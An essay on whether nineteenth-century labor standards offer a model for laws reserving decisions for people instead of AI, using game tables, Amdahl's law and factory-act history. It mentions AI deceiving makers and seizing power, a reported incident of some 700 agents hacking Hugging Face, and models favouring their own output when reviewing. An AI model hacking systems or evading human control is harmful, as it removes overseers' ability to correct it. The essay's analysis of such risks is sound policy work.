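# Where the labor standards analogy breaks down for limiting delegation to AI

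## The comparison and what it has to show

Delegation to AI means giving a task or decision to an AI system, with no person doing the task or deciding each case. A bank delegates when its software approves loans that no loan officer reviews. Firms and governments often have good reasons to delegate, since software may be cheaper, faster or more accurate than staff. They may also do it because their rivals have done it, or soon will. Every firm in an industry, or every state in a region, could then end up delegating decisions that all of them would have preferred to leave to people.

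In what economists and political scientists call a race to the bottom, each party drops a restraint because rivals may drop it first, though all would prefer that everyone kept it. Laws in industrial countries have sometimes stopped such races. Labor standards are legal minimums for work, such as age limits, maximum hours and safety rules. They bind all covered employers at once, so a mill owner who sends children home at six does not lose orders to one who keeps them until nine. Some people hope to limit delegation to AI in the same way, with rules that reserve a task or decision for people, or that require a person to approve it or be able to stop it. How reasonable that hope is depends on the conditions that made labor standards possible and how far they hold for AI.

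### Gradual disempowerment

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden event, such as an AI deceiving its makers and seizing power, or a criminal using one to build a weapon. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that doesn't require AIs to plot against people or suddenly become more capable. It argues that economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems cannot run without people. Household spending makes up around 70% of the US economy, and pay for labor has taken around 60% of US output for over a century. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy, and one that relies on human soldiers and police has to consider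 that they may refuse an order.

Modern societies' dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has seen one without it. The closest example is the rentier state, a government that lives mainly on oil or similar revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to push many countries in that direction. As AI outcompetes people in almost every role, they expect firms that keep strict human oversight of investment, supply and pricing to fall behind those that loosen it, and states that rely on people for defense, planning or regulation to lose ground to those that don't. Each loss of human influence makes the next one easier, because a company that grows rich by replacing people can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let it replace more of them. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence, or, in the worse outcome, become unable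 to secure land, energy or food against machine competitors, which they think could plausibly end in human extinction.

A natural reply is that the remedy lies in building AI that does as it is told. Researchers call this property intent alignment: the system tries to do what its user or operator wants. Kulveit and colleagues hold that it does not remove the danger, and a simple case shows why. Suppose a shipping company gives its purchasing to an AI system that does exactly what the managers want, which is to undercut the competition, and suppose the competitor has an equally obedient system. No machine has disobeyed anyone. Yet managers at either company who would like to take the decisions back cannot afford to, because the other company has not. The trouble lies in what the managers have reason to want, and an obedient system pursues that more effectively than a human purchasing department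 could. (Whether such systems might also help rivals agree to hold back is in dispute.)

This is an argument from incentives, with little measurement behind it. The paper has no data on firms that failed because they kept people in charge. The argument depends most on the claim that those who resist the pressure to remove people will eventually be replaced by those who do not. That is believable for a firm acting alone, but much less so for a whole industry under one law. Labor standards are the obvious example of a restraint that survived because nobody was free to drop it.

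Kulveit and colleagues consider rules of this kind, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI autonomy in particular fields, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Such rules give up something valuable, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. Less scrupulous countries may also overtake one that adopts the rules alone. Kulveit and colleagues add that minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions now apply to human workers, while employers face few equivalent costs when they use AI. The labor standards that serve as the precedent therefore give employers another reason to delegate to AI.

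### The race in numbers

A small example shows both the trap and the way out. Two firms, A and B, each earn $10 million a year while people make their main decisions. A firm that delegates those decisions to AI when its rival does not works faster and takes $6 million of the rival's business. Delegation also costs the firm $3 million, after allowing for savings on salaries, because its owners and managers lose control of the company and can no longer correct its mistakes in time. If both firms delegate, neither takes business from the other and each is $3 million worse off.

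| What the firms do | No rule: A, B | Fine of 5 on any firm that delegates: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep people deciding | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A delegates, B does not | 13, 4 | 8, 4 |
| B delegates, A does not | 4, 13 | 4, 8 |
| Both delegate | 7, 7 | 2, 2 |

In the column without a rule, A earns more by delegating whatever B does. If B keeps people in charge, A earns 13 by delegating and 10 by keeping people in charge. If B delegates, A earns 7 by delegating and 4 by keeping people in charge. The same is true for B, so both firms delegate and earn 7 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping people in charge.

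If a fine of 5 is always imposed for delegating, complying becomes the better choice. A now earns 10 by complying and 8 by delegating if B complies, or 4 and 2 if B does not. Both firms keep their people, neither pays the fine, and each is 3 better off than it would be without the fine. A promise between them would not have been enough, since each would still have gained 3 by breaking it.

The result depends on the numbers. A firm gains 3 by delegating, which is the 6 in business at stake minus the 3 in lost control, so the expected penalty has to exceed 3 to deter it. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, a fine of 5 becomes an expected penalty of 2.5, and firms again gain by delegating. If competition is fiercer and the business at stake is 12, the gain rises to 9, and a fine of 5 is too small even if every offender is caught. The law's scope matters as much, because a law that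 binds only A leaves A with 4 and B with 13, which is worse for A than having no law.

The example also assumes that delegation hurts the firms themselves. If the savings outweighed the lost control, both firms would gain by delegating together, and a limit would leave both worse off. The same holds if the harm falls on outsiders, and most of the harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe falls on workers and citizens, few of whom have a say in either firm's decisions. Nineteenth-century factory owners did not bear the worst of the long hours either. The table therefore shows how a common rule can hold once it exists, but not who would want one enough to get it passed.

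### The precedent

Governments built up labor standards piecemeal over more than a century. The main steps in Britain, in the United States and internationally were as follows.

| Year | Measure | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Health and Morals of Apprentices Act (Britain) | At most 12 hours' work a day for apprentices in textile mills, and an end to their night work; local magistrates appoint visitors to check |
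| 1833 | Factory Act (Britain) | No children under 9 in most textile mills; a 48-hour week for younger children and 69 hours for those aged 13 to 17; four government inspectors |
| 1844 | Factories Act (Britain) | A 12-hour day for adult women as well as teenagers; roughly half-days for children, now from age 8; guards on dangerous machinery |
| 1847 | Ten Hours Act (Britain) | A 10-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills, in full force from 1848 |
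| 1850 | Factory Act (Britain) | Fixed clock times for the same workers, in practice ten and a half hours a day, with an early stop on Saturdays |
| 1919 | International Labour Organization | A permanent body in which governments, employers and workers draft labor treaties; the first sets an 8-hour day and 48-hour week in industry |
| 1938 | Fair Labor Standards Act (United States) | A national minimum wage, overtime pay for long weeks, and a bar on shipping goods across state lines from plants that use child labor |

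Parliament took five Acts and 48 years to reach a workable limit of ten and a half hours a day, and that limit covered only women and teenagers in one industry. The 1850 Act lengthened the permitted working day by half an hour in exchange for fixed working times, because mill owners had evaded the 1847 Act by working people in staggered shifts.

The later entries deal with the problem of a rule that binds one firm but not its rival. A New England state legislature that shortened the working week had to consider that mills might move south, and Congress in 1938 treated substandard labor conditions as a form of unfair competition between states. The founders of the International Labour Organization applied the same reasoning to countries, writing in its constitution that a nation that fails to adopt humane labor conditions makes it harder for other nations to improve theirs.

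But international labor standards were always weaker than domestic ones. A labor treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and neither Britain nor the United States ratified the hours convention of 1919. Labor standards are therefore a strong precedent for limiting competitors under one government with courts and inspectors, but a much weaker one for limiting competing governments. Anyone who cites them in support of a worldwide limit on AI is relying on the weaker precedent.

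### A ban, a duty to decide, and a duty to keep a stop

People who call for "human control" of AI may have quite different rules in mind. For example, a legislature could ban any use of AI in criminal sentencing. It could let judges read an AI system's recommendation but require that a judge decide each sentence. Or it could let the system pass sentence by itself, as long as an official can suspend the system.

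These rules differ in their forgone gain, which is the output, speed, safety or power that a party gives up by keeping to a limit. The forgone gain is largest under a ban, because the court gets no use from the system. Under a duty to decide, the court gets the system's analysis, but the judge still has to spend hours on the cases. Under a duty to keep a stop, the court gives up almost nothing on a normal day. The rules also fail in different ways. A duty to decide can shrink to nominal oversight, in which a human approves decisions on paper but the AI system in fact makes them, as when a judge with two hundred files signs whatever the system proposes. A duty to keep a stop can fail because nobody uses the stop, even if it works perfectly.

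Factory law has close parallels for two of them. The minimum age set in 1833 was a ban, and the machine guards required in 1844 made the work less dangerous without stopping it. The duty to decide has no good parallel, since no factory act required an owner to exercise judgment.

Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 show how much the meanings can differ. On September 14 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists the code's red lines, which neither customers nor end users can override. Some prohibit the models from assisting a cyberattack or helping with weapons of mass destruction. These are meant to stop anyone, human or AI, from doing these things, whereas a ban on AI in sentencing reserves that work for people. Most of the other red lines concern people's ability to stop a model.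 A model must accept correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorized people, stay within the bounds its operator has set, and apply rules at least as strict to any other AI systems it hands work to.

The code would also have a model count any breach of conduct as a failure, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). A model that could finish a job only by breaking the rules should therefore leave it unfinished, which means Microsoft is giving up some gain. But the red lines would still allow a retailer to let a Microsoft model hire, fire and set prices without anyone's approval, provided the retailer had asked for that and someone authorized could switch the model off. The code also binds only one company, a difficulty that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, seems well aware of. He told reporters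 it was "clearly now time to coordinate among the labs", pointing to an incident in July in which some 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

The second proposal comes from Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on these lines during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Of the three proposals, this one most resembles the founding of the International Labour Organization, because it is addressed to competing states.

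"Control" leaves the main question open, however. A government could sign such a principle and then automate most of its ministries, arguing that a minister can still turn the systems off. Even that may be hard to guarantee. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

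Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew the line elsewhere in a statement that Newsweek reported in November 2026. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. On the most natural reading, people must decide matters of government but may delegate ordinary tasks to AI. This has the merit of restricting delegation where the stakes are highest while preserving most of the economic gain.

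Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to governing, which consists largely of tasks. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally make every decision while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text and tell them what the existing law is. Each of these is a task, but together they leave the politicians little governing to do. To apply the distinction, someone would have to say at what point completing tasks amounts to governing. The driving example doesn't help with this because it is far from that point.

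Of the three kinds of rule, the duty to keep a stop button is the easiest to agree on and probably the least useful against gradual disempowerment, because it guards against a system that disobeys. In the race described above, both firms' systems obey. Either firm could switch its system off, but neither does, because switching off alone would take it from 7 to 4 in the table. A ban or a duty to decide changes those figures when it is enforced on everyone, which a stop button does not, so the comparison with labor standards matters most for these two more burdensome kinds of limit.

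### Five conditions

The usual case against the comparison is that labor standards had circumstances on their side that limits on AI lack. There are five of them to test:

- **Cost.** Employers could bear what the rules took from them, and consumers could bear the higher prices.
- **Military stakes.** A country that shortened the working day did not thereby expose itself to defeat by one that had not.
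- **Constituency.** There was a group that gained from the rules, knew it, and could act together to win and defend them.
- **Visibility.** An inspector who walked into a mill could see a child at a machine.
- **Wealth.** Incomes were rising, which made it easier for families and firms to give up the extra hours.

A missing condition weakens the comparison only if the labor laws needed it, so finding that AI fails three or four conditions on such a list is not enough to reject the comparison. When Parliament passed the five Acts between 1802 and 1850, most factory workers had no vote. A voting working class therefore cannot have been a requirement for passing them, and its absence in a future fight over AI would not by itself defeat the comparison. The test under each heading is whether any labor law passed and lasted without the condition. If one did, the condition was helpful but not necessary.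 If every law that lasted had it, and limits on AI would not, the precedent gives much less reason for hope.

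## Costs added by labor standards and productivity lost by limiting AI

Labor standards made labor more expensive. A mill owner who obeyed them ran the same machines at the same speed, but for fewer hours or with older workers. A limit on delegation to AI slows a whole process toward the pace of the people in it. If AI becomes the main source of economic growth, keeping to such a limit could mean giving up most of that growth. A larger loss makes employers and voters less willing to accept the limit, and lets a firm earn more by breaking it.

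### The arithmetic of the two cases

If wages make up 30% of a manufacturer's total costs, a law that raises labor costs by 10% raises total costs by 3%. The manufacturer can raise prices, accept lower profits or try to recover the money with better machines. The effect was smaller in cotton spinning because raw material was the main expense. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx gives the weekly accounts of a spinning mill in 1871 that spent £342 on cotton and £52 on wages, out of total costs of £430. Wages were 12% of the total, so a 10% rise in wages would have added 1.2% to the mill's costs.

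Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and an AI system can do any part of it ten times faster. Without a limit, the job takes 10 hours. If a law reserves 5 of the original 100 hours for a person, who has to read the file and decide, the system does the other 95 hours' work in 9.5 hours and the whole job takes 14.5 hours. Output is then 6.9 times what it was before AI instead of 10 times, a loss of 31%. If the system is a hundred times faster, its part takes just under an hour, but the person still needs 5 hours. The job takes 5.95 hours, and output is 16.8 times the old level instead of 100 times, a loss of 83%.

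In general, if a share h of the work must stay with people and AI does the rest s times faster, output rises by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, the engineer who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence. As s grows, the factor approaches 1/h. If 5% of the work is reserved, an AI system can raise output at most twentyfold, however fast it is.

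| Share of work kept for people | AI 2 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 (17% lost) | 3.6 (64% lost) | 4.8 (95% lost) |
| 5% | 1.9 (5% lost) | 6.9 (31% lost) | 16.8 (83% lost) |
| 1% | 2.0 (1% lost) | 9.2 (8% lost) | 50 (50% lost) |
| 0.1% | 2.0 (0.1% lost) | 9.9 (1% lost) | 91 (9% lost) |

The same limit on AI loses a larger share of possible output as AI gets faster. If a law reserves 5% of the work for people, the loss is about as large as the cost of a labor standard when AI doubles the speed of the rest, but it is most of the possible output when AI is a hundred times faster. A ten-hour law, by contrast, takes the same share of the day from a mill whether its spindles are fast or slow.

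These losses are relative to what AI could have produced. If AI is a hundred times faster, a firm that keeps to the 5% rule still produces 16.8 times as much as it did before, so nobody has to be poorer than they are now. Whether people that rich would accept the loss is a separate question. The problem is that a competitor that ignores the rule produces six times as much as the firm that follows it.

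### People who work in parallel, and people who hurry

The formula assumes that the human step has a fixed length and can't overlap with the rest of the work, but neither assumption is quite true in an ordinary office.

While a loan officer reads one file, the AI system can prepare the next. If the system is ten times faster, each file takes it 9.5 hours and the officer 5, so the officer keeps up and the loss disappears. If it is a hundred times faster, it finishes a file in under an hour and the files pile up. The bank can then hire five or six officers for each system, which removes the delay but adds their pay to the cost. Suppose the original 100 hours of work cost $4,000 in wages and the AI system could do all of it for $40. Under the limit, a file costs $200 in wages and $38 for the system, or $238 in total. That is 5.95 times the cost without a limit, the same ratio the formula gives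 for time. Hiring doesn't help where the person has to act in the middle of a fast process, such as trading on a stock exchange.

The human step can also get shorter. If the system's summary lets the officer decide in one hour instead of five, output at the hundredfold speed rises from 16.8 times the old level to 51 times. At five minutes a file, it would be about 97 times, and the limit would barely reduce output. But someone who spends five minutes on a decision that used to take five hours is probably no longer making it. Complying with a duty to decide therefore reduces output least when the oversight is nominal.

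Or the step may get longer, because the system produces more than anyone can easily check. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and apply it to how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect that number to depend on the task, with critical work needing more accurate and more expensive oversight. A single review time set by law for all decisions would therefore be too long for some and too short for others.

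### Senior's last hour

Forecasts of ruin deserve some suspicion, because opponents of the factory laws made them too. The most famous came from Nassau Senior, professor of political economy at Oxford, who toured the cotton district around Manchester in the spring of 1837 and reported to the president of the Board of Trade. In *Letters on the Factory Act*, he claimed that a cotton mill made its whole net profit in the last hour of the working day, so a ten-hour law would be "utterly ruinous".

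The argument assumed a manufacturer who invests £100,000, with £80,000 going into the mill and its machinery and £20,000 into raw material and wages, and who sells £115,000 worth of goods a year. The law at the time allowed an average of eleven and a half hours of work a day, or 23 half-hours, so each half-hour accounts for £5,000 of the year's sales. The first twenty half-hours replace the £100,000 of capital, the next covers £5,000 of wear on the mill and machines, and only the last two yield the £10,000 of net profit. By this reasoning, cutting the day by an hour would eliminate the profit, and cutting it by an hour and a half would also leave nothing to replace the machines as they wear out.

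DeLong (2018), in *Senior's 'last hour'*, traces Senior's mistake to his treatment of working capital. A mill that runs for fewer hours uses less cotton and coal, and it may pay less in wages. By Senior's own account, the £20,000 of working capital turned over about five times a year. The £100,000 that the first twenty half-hours "replaced" was therefore the year's spending on materials and wages, most of which shrinks with the working day. Allowing for this substantially changes the mill's accounts for a ten-hour day. The last column assumes that wages were £30,000 of the £100,000 and that the owner kept paying them in full.

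| £ a year | 11½ hours | 10 hours, as Senior reckoned | 10 hours, pay falls with hours | 10 hours, full day's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 115,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Materials and wages | 100,000 | 100,000 | 87,000 | 90,900 |
| Wear on mill and machines | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Net profit | 10,000 | −5,000 | 8,000 | 4,100 |

The mill stays in profit even in the last column, and a price rise of about 6% would make up the owner's loss. The leading fine spinners had predicted a rise of 16%, an estimate that Senior passed on.

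Senior was right that idle machines are expensive. A mill owner named Ashworth told him that a laborer who puts down his spade idles eighteen pence worth of capital, while a mill hand who walks out idles £100 worth. Senior expected the motive for long hours to grow as machinery took up more of each owner's capital. AI makes idleness a much bigger problem, since the machine may be a hundred times faster than the person it waits for. Shortening the working day by 13% in a cotton mill could not cut output by much more than 13%, but with AI that fast, reserving 5% of the work for people can cut output by 83%. Senior's argument failed for cotton mills, but it may turn out to be roughly right for AI.

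Mill owners expected the worst from a ten-hour day, and Senior reported that Leonard Horner, the government inspector who enforced the factory law around Manchester, agreed it would have "the most fatal consequences". Others found the reasoning absurd, and in March 1844 The Spectator mocked the idea that one particular hour yields pure profit. Parliament passed the ten-hour law in 1847, and DeLong notes that the cotton industry did not go bankrupt. British mills used nearly twice as much raw cotton in 1860 as in 1850.

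That growth doesn't prove that the law cost the industry nothing, because new machinery and new markets would have expanded it anyway. But Senior had also warned that Britain would lose the foreign buyers who took three-quarters of its cotton goods, and he put the usual working day in foreign mills at thirteen hours or more. Britain shortened its working day and kept its export trade. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a country could limit AI before its rivals do, though Britain had better machinery than its rivals and was giving up an hour or two of work a day rather than five-sixths of its output.

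### Shorter hours that paid for themselves

The corrected accounts still treat a worker's eleventh hour of the day as equally productive as the first. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, checked this with records from the First World War. Britain had suspended its limits on hours in war plants, and many men worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In 1915 the government set up a committee on munitions workers' health, and its investigators copied hours and output from factory wage records. Employers had counted output carefully because they paid most of the workers by the piece.

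The main data come from about a year in one large Midlands factory and cover about 100 women turning fuze bodies, 40 women milling screw threads, 56 men sizing fuze bodies and 15 youths boring caps. There are 122 weekly observations, with working weeks of 24 to 72.5 hours. Below 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers made about as much in 56 hours as in 70. For the same number of hours, Sunday work reduced output by about 10%, and Pencavel estimates that six eight-hour days yielded slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

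The factory law in force in 1837 allowed 69 hours a week, and the 1850 Act cut that to 60. The cut would have cost mill owners nothing if cotton workers had tired as munitions workers did, but they probably tired less. The machines set much of the pace in a cotton mill, and Senior described most of the work as watching them and joining broken threads. The munitions sample is also small and comes from a time of national emergency, but it left out workers who had fallen ill from overwork, so it may understate how much long hours wear people out. Shorter hours probably recovered part of their cost in the mills, but nobody can say how much.

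This makes labor standards look less costly, but it also makes them a weaker precedent for limiting AI. An employer who loses nothing by shortening the day can do so without falling behind competitors, so a law that forces the change is correcting a bad habit. There is some evidence of such habits. William Mather cut the week at the Salford Iron Works from 53 hours to 48 in 1893 and judged the result a success. The government followed his example at some of its own works, but most private employers found reasons to doubt his findings. Those who want to bind AI companies need cases in which competitors gave up something profitable. The later move from 48 hours toward 40 is a better precedent, because hours in that range were fully productive in Pencavel's data. He also cites a conjecture by the economist Edward Denison that a 10% cut from a 40-hour week would lower output by 6%.

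None of these laws shows whether a labor rule could survive a very heavy cost. The nearest test is the abolition of slavery in most British colonies, which Parliament enacted in 1833, the same year as the Factory Act. Sugar production in Jamaica fell steeply after full emancipation in 1838, and the government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending, while the freed people got nothing. The law still lasted, so a low cost was not necessary, provided that the public cared enough and the government compensated those who lost money. But that was a single payment for a loss concentrated in a few colonies, whereas compensating companies for a limit on AI would mean paying them more every year as the restricted systems improved.

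### The gain from cheating

Kulveit and colleagues expect costly limits to be stopgaps, in large part because of the temptation to evade them. They have the same worry about restrictions on AI ownership of assets, progressive taxes on AI revenue to subsidize human participation, and cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous. They warn that a company with enough to gain may hand authority to AI regardless of the spirit or the letter of the law.

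The temptation to cheat could grow quickly as AI gets faster, as a rough calculation shows. A mill owner who secretly ran for twelve hours when the law allowed ten and a half got at most 14% more output. If the law requires people to do 5% of the work, a firm that secretly gives that share to AI gets 45% more output when AI is ten times faster than people, and 495% more when it is a hundred times faster. Suppose that inspectors catch half of all offenders and that the firm can sell whatever it makes at the same price. To deter the firm, the fine has to exceed 90% of a year's lawful sales in the first case and nearly ten years' sales in the second. Including the cost of making the extra goods would lower both figures. Few companies could pay ten years' sales, and raising a fine beyond what a firm can pay doesn't deter it further, so the state would have to close firms or imprison managers.

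The argument is weaker where the person who could break the limit doesn't keep the gains. If a law reserves criminal sentencing for judges, the public may lose a good deal in speed and savings, but a judge who breaks the law by letting software decide gains only some free time. That still tempts a judge with a heavy caseload, but the temptation doesn't grow in proportion to the software's capabilities. Limits on courts and ministries should therefore hold up better than limits on companies that compete on price. Kulveit and colleagues allow that limits may be important steps toward more robust solutions.

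### What a limit would cost in 2026

A hundredfold speed-up across a whole job is still hypothetical in most fields. Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that people are still so involved in office work that requiring their involvement would reduce productivity only slightly.

AI companies' own research is a good place to look for productivity lost by limiting AI, because their staff have the best models and strong reasons to use them. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A law requiring human involvement in every change would have affected only the other 12%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some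 components. Amdahl's law predicts this when some steps get much faster and others don't.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 29, 2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which doesn't require the scientists to leave. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes coding agents as speeding up AI research but performing unevenly. If AI contributes more to each new model, a rule that holds research to the pace of human review will sacrifice more productivity with each one.

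Human review also catches mistakes. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let them do the reviewing. An employer in this position would keep people in charge anyway, so a law requiring it would cost very little.

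The national figures are consistent with this. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". But current gains are not a reliable measure of the productivity a limit would forgo in the future. If firms still have people check nearly everything, the checking takes up most of the time, so the gains will look small even where the AI is very fast. The forgone gain would become visible only once some firms stopped checking.

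Driving is the clearest case where that has already happened. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). On those figures, a law requiring human drivers would turn every 18 injury crashes into 100. Labor standards never posed this problem, because machine guards and shorter hours made factory work safer, so there was a humane case for the legal limits. With driverless taxis, the humane case is against a limit, and anyone who defends one has to explain why human control of a car is worth the extra injuries. It probably isn't, which is a good reason to leave driving out of any general limit.

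The falling price of AI also makes human approval a larger share of the cost of a task. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. Answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. If an AI system assesses an insurance claim for $100 and a person then approves it for $20, the approval is a sixth of the total. If the price of the assessment falls 13-fold a year while wages stay the same, the approval makes up 72% of the total after one year and 97% after two. Actual bills will fall more slowly, because firms tend to move to better and more expensive models, but in two years the approval will still be the only item worth cutting to save money.

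### Limits on a few decisions

Supporters of limits have a good reply, which is that a law could reserve far less than 5% of all work for humans. It could cover only a few high-stakes decisions, such as prison sentences or the removal of a child from its parents. If those make up 0.1% of the work, the productivity loss is 1% when AI is ten times faster than humans and 9% when it is a hundred times faster. The 1% loss is smaller than the cost of many labor standards.

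For some decisions, limiting AI may not reduce productivity. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it or executing a trade, and they want stricter safeguards for the latter. They also point out that rigorous monitoring adds to the cost of delegating high-consequence tasks to AI, perhaps so much that a human becomes cheaper. In those cases, employers would choose a person even without a limit on AI.

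How long human review remains worth its cost depends mainly on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a bank uses a system to approve or reject business loans, and each wrong decision costs $20,000. The system errs in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches half of the errors, so review saves an average of $200 a loan. The reviewer costs $50 a loan and also overturns 1% of the system's correct decisions, at $5,000 each, which adds an average of $49 a loan. Review therefore leaves the bank about $100 a loan better off. If the system's error rate falls to 0.2%, review saves only $20 a loan but still costs about $100, so the bank loses about $80 a loan by keeping the reviewer. In this example, review breaks even at an error rate of about 1%.

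While human review makes a bank's decisions more accurate, a duty to review requires only what is already profitable, much as limiting tired munitions workers to a 60-hour week did. Once review stops improving accuracy, the duty sacrifices productivity, and the bank needs another reason to keep a person in the decision. Supporters may say that a borrower should be able to argue with somebody, or that people who stop making decisions will lose the ability to make them. These reasons still hold as the software improves, but they have to outweigh a growing loss. That loss grows sooner in fields where a rival can exploit a delay of minutes or seconds, and warfare is the extreme case.

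Narrow limits would do little about the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which comes largely from economies and governments that no longer need people's work. A country could reserve every prison sentence and declaration of war for humans, lose very little output, and still employ almost nobody. To keep its tax revenue dependent on wages, it would have to reserve a large part of all work, perhaps the 20% in the first row of the earlier table. At that share, AI that raises productivity a hundredfold in the remaining work would leave the country with less than a twentieth of the output it could have had.

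## Military advantage as a reason to delegate

A country that holds much of its work to a human pace gives up most of the output AI could add and the weapons that output would have paid for. Its citizens may accept being less rich than they could be, but they will object if a neighbor that delegated more work to AI can invade them. Opponents of the Ten Hours Act warned that Britain would lose customers, but few of them thought the Act would let France conquer it.

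### Losing a customer and losing a war

A firm that follows a costly rule while its rival breaks it loses sales, but it can complain to a regulator, sue, cut costs or wait for better times. If it goes bankrupt, its staff can look for other jobs under the same laws. A state that loses a war may lose the power to keep any of its laws. Poland's parliament adopted a modern constitution on May 3, 1791. Russia invaded a year later, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Britain's Parliament could compensate the slave owners whose business it ended, but no court or treasury had authority over the three empires to compensate the Poles.

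Defeat also removes the threat of later retaliation, which can lead rivals to keep promises without a court. In the earlier example, a firm that broke its promise to leave decisions to people earned 13 in a year instead of 10. But if the two firms compete for many years, the other can retaliate by delegating too, which leaves both with 7. The firm that cheated then gains 3 once and loses 3 every year afterwards. Cheating is therefore unprofitable for a firm that values each year's income at more than half of the previous year's.

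Suppose now that the players are two states, and that the first to delegate has some chance of winning so decisively that it takes over the other's income and earns 20 a year from then on. If it doesn't win, its rival delegates too and both earn 7. With a 10% chance of decisive victory, a state that breaks its promise can expect 8.3 a year afterwards, so a patient state still prefers to hold back and earn 10. With a 25% chance it can expect 10.25, and no amount of patience makes the promise worth keeping. The break-even point is about 23%. Each state also knows that its rival can make the same calculation and that the loser gets nothing.

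The example leaves out the destruction war causes, which matters when countries have nuclear weapons. A country cannot safely conquer a rival whose submarines would survive to destroy its cities, so the chance of decisive victory between the largest powers is probably close to zero today. Restraint between the United States and China is therefore less hopeless than it appears from the figures, unless one of them comes to fear that AI will help the other find its submarines. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it cannot rely on the same deterrent.

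Kulveit and colleagues list geopolitical competition first among the reasons for states to adopt AI. They expect the pressure to grow as AI becomes more powerful, because states care about their relative strength. They also see an advantage in moving first in weapons, economic planning and diplomacy. Including economic planning extends the argument well beyond the army. If a planning ministry run by AI makes a country richer, and the country can spend that wealth on weapons, then requiring human approval in a civilian office can look like a military weakness.

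They also describe two incentives that don't depend on a foreign enemy. AI can run an administration around the clock at lower cost, and AI officials, if the government can control them, don't take bribes, build their own followings or object on grounds of conscience. A government that wants obedient officials for its own reasons can always cite a foreign threat. However, they offer no more evidence about states than about firms, and history provides stronger support for a general pressure to keep up than for an advantage in going first. Britain, for example, first sent tanks into battle in 1916, but Germany made the best use of them in 1940.

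### Armies that needed healthy recruits

Military interest has sometimes favored labor standards. A conscript army needs fit young men, and working nights in a mill may leave a child unfit to serve later. According to an often-told account, this concern led Prussia to regulate child labor. In 1828 Lieutenant General Heinrich Wilhelm von Horn reported to King Frederick William III that the factory districts of the Rhineland could not supply their full share of recruits. The king told his ministers to look into it, and a regulation of March 1839 barred children under 9 from factories and mines and limited those under 16 to ten hours a day.

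Historians have good reasons to doubt that the general's warning was decisive. The regulation came eleven years later. The education ministry had begun asking officials about factory children in 1824, four years before Horn wrote, because the children were missing school. The regulation made schooling or literacy a condition of factory work. The Rhineland's provincial assembly also asked for a law in 1837. The warning probably helped by showing the king that the state had an interest in mill children's welfare, but it was one motive among several. The army's interest did not extend to enforcement, since Prussia appointed no factory inspectors until 1853.

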